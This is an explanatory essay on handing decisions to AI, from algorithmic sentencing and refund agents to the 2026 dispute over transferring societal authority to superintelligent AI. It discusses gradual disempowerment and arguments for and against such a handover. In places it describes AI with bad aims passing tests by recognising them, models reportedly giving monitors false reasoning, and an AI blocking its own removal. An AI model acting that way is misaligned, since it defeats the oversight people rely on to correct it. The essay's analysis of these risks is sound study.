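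The objection is most convincing for criminal sentences. A sentence depends partly on predicting whether someone will reoffend, which software may do more accurately than a judge. But in sentencing, one member of a community also condemns another on behalf of the rest, telling him that he did wrong and what he will lose for it. A program can produce the same words, but it has no freedom to lose and doesn't share in the community's life. If condemnation has to come from someone who shares that life, a court owes the defendant a human judge even when the program would choose a fairer prison term.

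Huq replies that human judgment can be undignified too. A judge in an overloaded court may rush through a defendant's case, air their failings in public and dislike them. Some defendants might find a machine less humiliating. The Regulatory Review adds that many people prefer automated services, and that eBay customers who use the site's automated dispute tool are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. But a dispute over an online purchase has little in common with a prison sentence. Huq concedes that machines may do worse than people at fundamental value choices, and deciding how harshly to punish burglary seems to be one.

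Courts could let each defendant choose between a human judge and a machine, which would respect people on both sides of this argument. But the choice would be free only if the two options were otherwise similar. A defendant who would wait eight months in jail for a human judge but could be sentenced by a machine today is under pressure to accept the machine.

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) asks whether AI should replace appeal judges instead of assisting them. Appeal judges mostly apply the law to given facts, so their work may look easier to automate than a trial. But their rulings often guide later cases, so replacing them would also give AI a share in making the law. It seems safer to keep judges in charge and use software to check their consistency. For example, a judge could write down a provisional sentence first, and the software could then flag that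 it is twice as long as usual for similar crimes. The argument from dignity gives much less reason to keep a person in charge of calculating housing benefits, because that calculation doesn't condemn anyone.

### Agents that can go beyond their limits

An agent with enough freedom can also make decisions that nobody meant to hand over. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) opposes building agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. The paper ranks systems by how much the AI controls. At the lowest level, the AI produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, it chooses among paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it decides how to use the available tools, and at the fourth, it plans many steps. A fully autonomous agent, at the highest level, creates new tools for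 itself.

Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and found that many risks grow with autonomy. This is especially clear for security. Developers who control all the code an agent can use can stop it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes new code might create a connection that nobody foresaw. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

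The false alarm is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is weaker support for a rule about every agent, since few agents could do comparable damage. The paper's conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also harder to defend now that people leave coding agents to work for hours. But many of those agents work inside a sandbox, so they aren't fully autonomous in the paper's sense. The same agent may be fully autonomous if it has permission to do nearly everything.

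Few people defend full autonomy outright. Mitchell and colleagues cite supporters who hope that it would help us understand human intelligence or make up for human error. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* offers a more practical defence of wider autonomy, describing a shift towards agents earning autonomy by showing that they perform well. For example, a refund agent might at first ask before every payment, then, after several thousand good decisions, ask only before unusual ones.

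Earned autonomy relies on an agent's record, which covers only situations the agent has already met. Five thousand good payments of 40 dollars are little evidence of how it would handle a payment of a million dollars. An agent that pursues bad goals while working exactly as its developers built it could also build up a good record on purpose, and the companion report excludes such agents. A good record should therefore widen an agent's permissions only for decisions similar in kind and size to those it has already made.

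The two sides agree on a lot. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous agents, and the companion report lists interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles. But Mitchell and colleagues want people to always keep some control, however capable AI becomes, whereas earned autonomy has no obvious stopping point. For a single kind of decision, a permanent limit has little downside. A shop can give its agent more and more freedom over refunds without ever letting it change its own permissions.

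### Conditions for a handover

People who disagree about rights and responsibility still ask for many of the same safeguards. Huq wants governments to test and audit their systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Mitchell and colleagues want reliable ways to override an agent. The Singapore companion report adds traceable identities, records and monitoring while the agent runs. The table adds the need to undo mistakes and applies all these demands to the refund agent.

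| Condition | What it requires | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | Error rates on real cases, broken down by cost and by group, with and without a reviewer | Staff judge 5,000 old claims without seeing the agent's answers, then compare |
| Reversibility | Time and means to undo a mistake before it does lasting harm | The agent can pay only up to a fixed limit, and only to the card used for the purchase |
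| Independent monitoring | Checks by someone who doesn't gain from a good result | An outside auditor samples paid and refused claims every month |
| A named responsible party | Someone who knows the system's limits, can change how it works and answers for the results | The finance director, after training on the agent's known faults |
| The ability to take control back | A tested way to stop the system, and people who can do its work | Staff switch the agent off for one day each quarter and handle claims themselves |

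Some of these conditions can partly make up for others. If the shop can recover a mistaken refund, it can start with limited evidence and learn from small errors. Nobody can give back a year in prison, so a court would need far better evidence before relying on software, and it would still have to answer the argument that a person should decide the sentence. Good performance can't replace a named responsible party, because a customer whom the agent wrongly accuses of fraud still needs someone to correct the mistake. Monitoring has to continue for as long as the agent works, because its software will change.

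To take control back for good, the shop also has to retire the agent safely. The companion report leaves this to future research but lists some of the steps: cancelling the agent's passwords and other credentials, ending its background tasks, shutting down any helper agents it started, and keeping the records. If the shop switched off the main agent but missed a helper with its own access to the payment service, that helper could keep issuing refunds.

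## Whether society should hand authority to superintelligent AI

In late 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about what they call a handover, a lasting transfer of authority over society's major decisions from people to superintelligent AI. Such AI would far exceed people at almost every intellectual task. By contrast, a shop that lets an AI agent decide refunds can switch it off and give the work back to the clerks. Nobody has tried a handover, so the argument rests more on forecasts and values than on measurements.

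### What a handover would involve

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes "handoverism" as a vision in which humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. She had trouble finding a concrete account of how this would work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five versions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from violence and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone, so an AI in that role would presumably leave most choices to people. Teslo thinks the blogger Scott Alexander favours "God", the version that goes furthest. In it, people first satisfy themselves that an AI is fully aligned, roughly that it has the aims they want it to have, and then let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

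Whether people can take authority back from an AI matters more than how many decisions it makes. An AI that sets every tax rate under a law that parliament can repeal next week has less authority than one that runs only the army but that nobody can dismiss. AI can also gain power without people losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what else must be true for AI's gain in power to disempower people. For example, software that designs better medicines gains influence over treatment but may give patients more control over their lives.

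People in this debate make three claims that are easy to confuse: that a handover will happen, that it would be good, and that it is better than the alternatives. Teslo's essay opens with an unnamed employee of a large AI company who thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence from being built, and who sees no option but a handover once it exists. He would prefer another outcome, but he is more afraid that everyone might die. He therefore expects a handover and prefers it to extinction, but doesn't call it good. Counting him as either a supporter or an opponent in a survey would misrepresent his view.

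### The dispute of November 2026

Teslo published her essay on 11 November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She wrote that many people there consider handing control to a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. She couldn't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

A week later, OpenAI published Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, an essay in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave his own views. Ball had adapted it from a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments. He said he despised this consensus and argued that people share it because they think that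 future is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

Two executives at rival companies made similar statements without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November.

On 25 November, Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited an Anthropic slide from several years earlier, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control, and that the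 company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (凤凰网, 2026), he added that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished government from tasks that AI might complete by itself, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

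The phrase "free will" came from Axios's headline and from critics. Mills's sources had described only giving up some decision-making power. Amodei also wrote in his post that handing government to AI is a bad idea, which contradicts the view the sources described, so he was disputing more than the headline. Axios stood by its report. Axios and Amodei could both be right, since employees may disagree with their chief executive.

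| Claim | What it rests on | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei opposes government by AI | His own post | It documents his stated view |
| Amodei wants AI to make some life-critical decisions | An interview in February 2026 | It documents his stated view |
| Some Anthropic employees favour a handover | Unnamed sources, in Mills | It doesn't show how many |
| A lab employee sees no alternative after superintelligence | Teslo's account of a conversation | It describes one unnamed person |
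| 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover | Teslo's estimate, as Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports it | It is one person's estimate |

### What Amodei had said before

In a February interview with The New York Times, Amodei favoured leaving "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI, and said society would need time to adapt. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems could lead research laboratories and give orders to the humans in them. Mills lists these remarks alongside Amodei's view that democracies may eventually need autonomous weapons.

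Most of them fit the distinction Amodei drew in November. An AI that decides when to brake, or which compound to test next, is working towards an aim that someone else set. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less easily. It describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, using criteria that could derive from human values. Amodei didn't recommend this arrangement, but deciding what people should receive, and for what, is a large part of governing.

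The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. That allowed Williams to argue on 5 December that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. A day earlier, Mowshowitz had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), finding that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a 2023 slide, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval.

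Mowshowitz's reading of Amodei's stated views seems more accurate. Other Anthropic leaders' statements are evidence of what the company might do, but weak evidence of what Amodei believes. Still, Amodei hasn't explained when a collection of tasks becomes government. If AI systems approved medicines, set research budgets, controlled traffic and decided what work to reward, each might count as a task, but together they would cover much of what a state does.

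Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praise human control while selling products that automate just as much. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents with an AI reviewer, which supports his point about the products. His rivals also have a commercial reason to support human control. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of giving up decisions is adding to a public backlash against AI.

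### The arguments for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a philosophy blogger and former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, defends handover in detail in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The blogger argues that AI could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can train an AI to be honest and compassionate, whereas evolution shaped people without a moral aim. The blogger also argues that a superintelligent AI would understand the consequences of its decisions better than any cabinet.

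Bentham's Bulldog thinks that countering some threats could require faster decisions than any human can make. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects "powerful AI" to work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, with millions of copies running at once. While a legislature spent a year debating a bill, each copy could do 10 to 100 years of work. If hostile AI systems developed new weapons at that pace, a government that waited for its committees might respond too late.

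Supporters can also point to how badly people govern. Human officials designed Robodebt, and officers bypassed the warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. An AI could do better without being perfect. According to Mills, some supporters consider it irrational, or even unethical, to refuse a handover once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person.

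But an AI doesn't need the authority to govern in order to cure a disease. It can design a drug while a legislature decides who pays for it, so society can get most of the medical benefits without handing over authority. The argument for handing over authority is stronger in emergencies that leave no time for a human decision. Even then, a legislature could authorise a narrow response in advance, as navies do with guns that automatically shoot down missiles.

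Bentham's Bulldog gives four replies to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise people. Voters already give power to representatives, so giving it to wise AIs might improve on that practice. People could also keep control of nearby resources while AI directs the use of distant parts of space. Digital minds, meaning AIs whose welfare matters morally, might one day greatly outnumber people, and a system run only by humans could deny them any say. And on some views, the quality of a government's decisions matters more than who makes them.

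Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge governments only by their results. Someone who does has a good reason to prefer a better decision-maker, but someone who thinks people are entitled to govern themselves, even badly, does not. The comparison with elected representatives doesn't settle the disagreement, because voters can remove a representative at the next election but might not be able to remove a superintelligent AI.

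Even this defence doesn't support handing over power today. Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions:

- strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own
- real ability in moral philosophy
- willingness to change its values for good reasons
- preferences that are otherwise stable
- enough intelligence for the decisions it will make
- a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company

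People should then go through a period of making the most important decisions mostly in consultation with AI. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current systems fail at least one of these conditions because they lack consistent preferences.

### From driverless cars to government

Supporters of handover often cite self-driving cars, according to Mills. They argue that people should drive much less or stop driving once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's injury record makes that position reasonable. The argument is harder to apply to government, because voters disagree about what a government should try to achieve, whereas nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad.

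Suppose a town can afford a hospital, a road or a tax cut, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Hospital | Road | Tax cut |
| Group B | Road | Tax cut | Hospital |
| Group C | Tax cut | Hospital | Road |

Suppose a town must choose between a hospital, a road and a tax cut, and its voters fall into three equal groups. Groups A and C prefer the hospital to the road, A and B prefer the road to the tax cut, and B and C prefer the tax cut to the hospital. Whatever the town chooses, two-thirds of its voters would have preferred the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. Even if a superintelligent AI knew every voter's wishes perfectly and could predict exactly what each option would do, it would have no majority wish to carry out. It would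 need a rule for choosing between the groups, and choosing that rule is a political decision.

People may still disagree after deeper reflection. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that after ideal reflection, 50 percent of people might accept totalism, which judges a population by its total welfare. Another 30 percent would hold a person-affecting view, which gives priority to making people better off over creating more happy people. The other 20 percent would count an extra life as good only if its welfare passed some threshold. The AI would decide as if these groups had seats in a parliament.

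This is a serious attempt at fairness, but that parliament's voting rules matter as much as how its seats are divided. Under simple majority voting, the totalists would need only one more seat to win every vote. They might then fill the universe with huge numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. The third group would consider that worse than an empty universe, and data such as crash records could not show which group was right.

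An AI could still greatly improve the factual side of government by estimating how many lives the hospital would save or what the road would cost. Voters who share an aim could test its forecasts, much as regulators test cars. But a good forecasting record doesn't entitle the AI to choose the aim, just as driving well doesn't entitle a robotaxi to choose its passenger's destination.

### Control that people couldn't take back

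Society could attempt a permanent handover only once. State regulators could send Cruise's cars back to testing with drivers because they still had the power to revoke the company's permits. An AI in charge of the courts, the army and the budget could prevent anyone from revoking its authority. Even if it governed well for fifty years, later generations might want something else and have no way to get it.

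Everything would therefore depend on checking the AI's values beforehand. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 candidate AIs have bad aims. All 900 good ones pass the tests, but so do 80 of the bad ones, because they recognise the tests and behave well. About 8 percent of the AIs that pass then have bad aims, barely less than the original 10 percent. If only one bad candidate passed, the figure would be about 0.1 percent. Nobody yet knows how often a capable AI with bad aims would pass, but unreleased models have reportedly given their monitors false versions of their reasoning, which is a reason not to assume that this would be rare.

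Even an AI with good values would raise the problem of who controls it. If it obeyed its developer, giving it authority would in practice give that authority to a company. If it obeyed nobody, citizens would have no one to appeal to. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) argues that concentrated power is the largest long-run risk from AI. Ball wants a balance in which no small group can dominate everyone else, but he opposes spreading power as widely as possible, because any malicious person might then be able to harm millions.

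### Losing influence without choosing to

People could end up with little control even if everyone rejected a handover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen through small improvements in AI, without any system seizing power. Today, people influence the economy, culture and the state partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without their work. AI that replaces human workers and thinking can weaken both kinds of influence.

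The shop owner might hand over control without ever deciding to. She first replaces her clerks with software because a competitor has done so and cut its prices. She then lets the software choose suppliers because it gets better deals. She loses money each time she overrules it, so she does so less often. After a few years, she no longer knows the suppliers, and the staff who did have left. She still owns the shop and could legally change any decision, but doing so might bankrupt her.

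Ball sees the same pattern in governments. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and taxpayers to fund them, so they had to bargain with the population. Robots and software could replace the soldiers and officials, and data centres could produce the revenue. Suppose 80 of every 100 euros in tax come from people's work, so that a general strike would soon leave the government short of money. If data centres produced those 80 euros instead, the same strike would threaten only the other 20. Ball warns that people could lose their power even if they kept voting.

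Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. Companies that earn more by replacing workers can spend more on lobbying against limits, and AI-generated media can make the change seem normal. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, compared the process to the decline of the English aristocracy. The aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but most failed to share in the new industrial wealth. Kings also became figureheads. In both cases, though, power passed to other people, and many of their descendants eventually got the vote. Gradual disempowerment could instead move power to machines, or to the few people who own them.

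There is limited evidence that the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe is already at work. Many users have given coding agents broad permissions, and Claude leads part of Anthropic's research. These are signs of growing delegation, but the users and the company can still withdraw it. Ball points out that five or ten years ago, believers in the silent consensus would probably have predicted far more unemployment at today's level of AI than there is.

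People may stop understanding AI's decisions before they lose legal authority over them. According to Castro, the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A parliament could then still have the power to change how AI runs the financial system, but no member would know what to change.

### Whether anyone can prevent it

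The belief that a handover is inevitable can help bring it about, because people who think they can't stop it have little reason to try. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes inevitability as a story that technology leaders promote, together with the idea that only they can keep humanity safe from what they build. The story suits their interests, but it could still be true, because companies and countries compete and one that refuses to delegate may fall behind.

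Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. If developers generally feel this way, then "inevitable" means only that no company will stop alone, and a law that bound all of them could change that. Ball accepts that his optimism could be wrong. He said at Harvard that if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go.

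Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about the alternatives. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan for what to do after building superintelligence. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed this unspoken consensus. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI, and to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz objects that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz considers every alternative worse than a handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

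Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) take a different view of the timing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system, for example, still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable and persuade patients to accept it. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

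Much of government is open-ended in this sense, so AI's ability to solve famous mathematical problems is weak evidence of how well it would govern. But slow organisations offer less protection where individuals can delegate on their own, as users of coding agents do when they grant standing permissions. Kapoor and his co-authors recommend institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about the pace of change, governments have time to reform institutions and build resilience.

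### Bans, expiry dates and votes

The most direct safeguard is to ban the technology that would make a handover possible. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalise AI that already exists. Such a ban is hard to define because it would come too late if it covered only finished superintelligence, but may catch useful products if it also covers precursors.

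Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI building better AI (recursive self-improvement), a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. This is closer to what some industry leaders say they want. Amodei wrote in November that society may need to limit recursive self-improvement, and that it isn't safe to let Claude build the next generation of models without substantial human oversight and understanding. Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling the process if it were unrestrained. In January, Amodei had preferred to start with limited rules while evidence accumulated, so he might support a narrow rule and still oppose the wider ban.

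Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) points out that strong legislation on AI would still need President Trump's signature. Neither ban would prevent gradual disempowerment, since AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to replace most clerks and officials.

Legislators could also give any delegated power an expiry date. For example, a law might let an AI manage the electricity supply for five years, with its authority then lapsing unless parliament renewed it. People would then have to justify continuing the arrangement rather than ending it. Expiry would work only if people could still run the grid themselves, so the law would also have to pay for trained staff and regular practice. The AI also must not control the police or courts that enforce the expiry. If each five-year term carried a 2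 percent chance that people couldn't end it, the chance of losing control within a hundred years would be about 33 percent. Expiry dates therefore suit narrow powers much better than authority over a whole society.

Public consent to handing over authority would be hard to arrange. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would if asked. A referendum could put the matter to voters, but today's majority would be giving away the votes of people who aren't born yet. That seems a good reason to rule out any permanent transfer, whatever the result. Voters might also take advice from the AI that would gain authority, and even specialists can absorb an AI agent's preferences without noticing.

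Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a handover could happen democratically if societies gave AI systems political rights as digital minds, because the systems could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. If some AI systems have morally important interests, those interests deserve protection, but giving each system a vote would let a company with enough computers create nine billion copies of one system and outvote every human alive.

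Williams describes handover as "extremely unpopular" with the general public, but much of the polling that news reports cite in this dispute is about other subjects. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026, 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, but many of them may have been thinking about their electricity bills. Castro also mentions broad support for greater oversight of AI, which is more relevant but doesn't show which decisions people would let AI make. Pollsters would learn more by naming a decision, such as setting prison terms or interest rates, and specifying whether people could later take it back from AI. They could then ask separately whether respondents expect AI to make that decision and whether they want it to.

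Voters and legislators also need to know how much companies have already delegated to AI. Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, wants governments to get reports on how much of the relevant research AI companies have automated, according to Mowshowitz. Ball proposes that people should be able to trace any high-stakes AI action that affects bystanders to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. He also wants strong privacy protection, so that people could still use AI anonymously in many settings.
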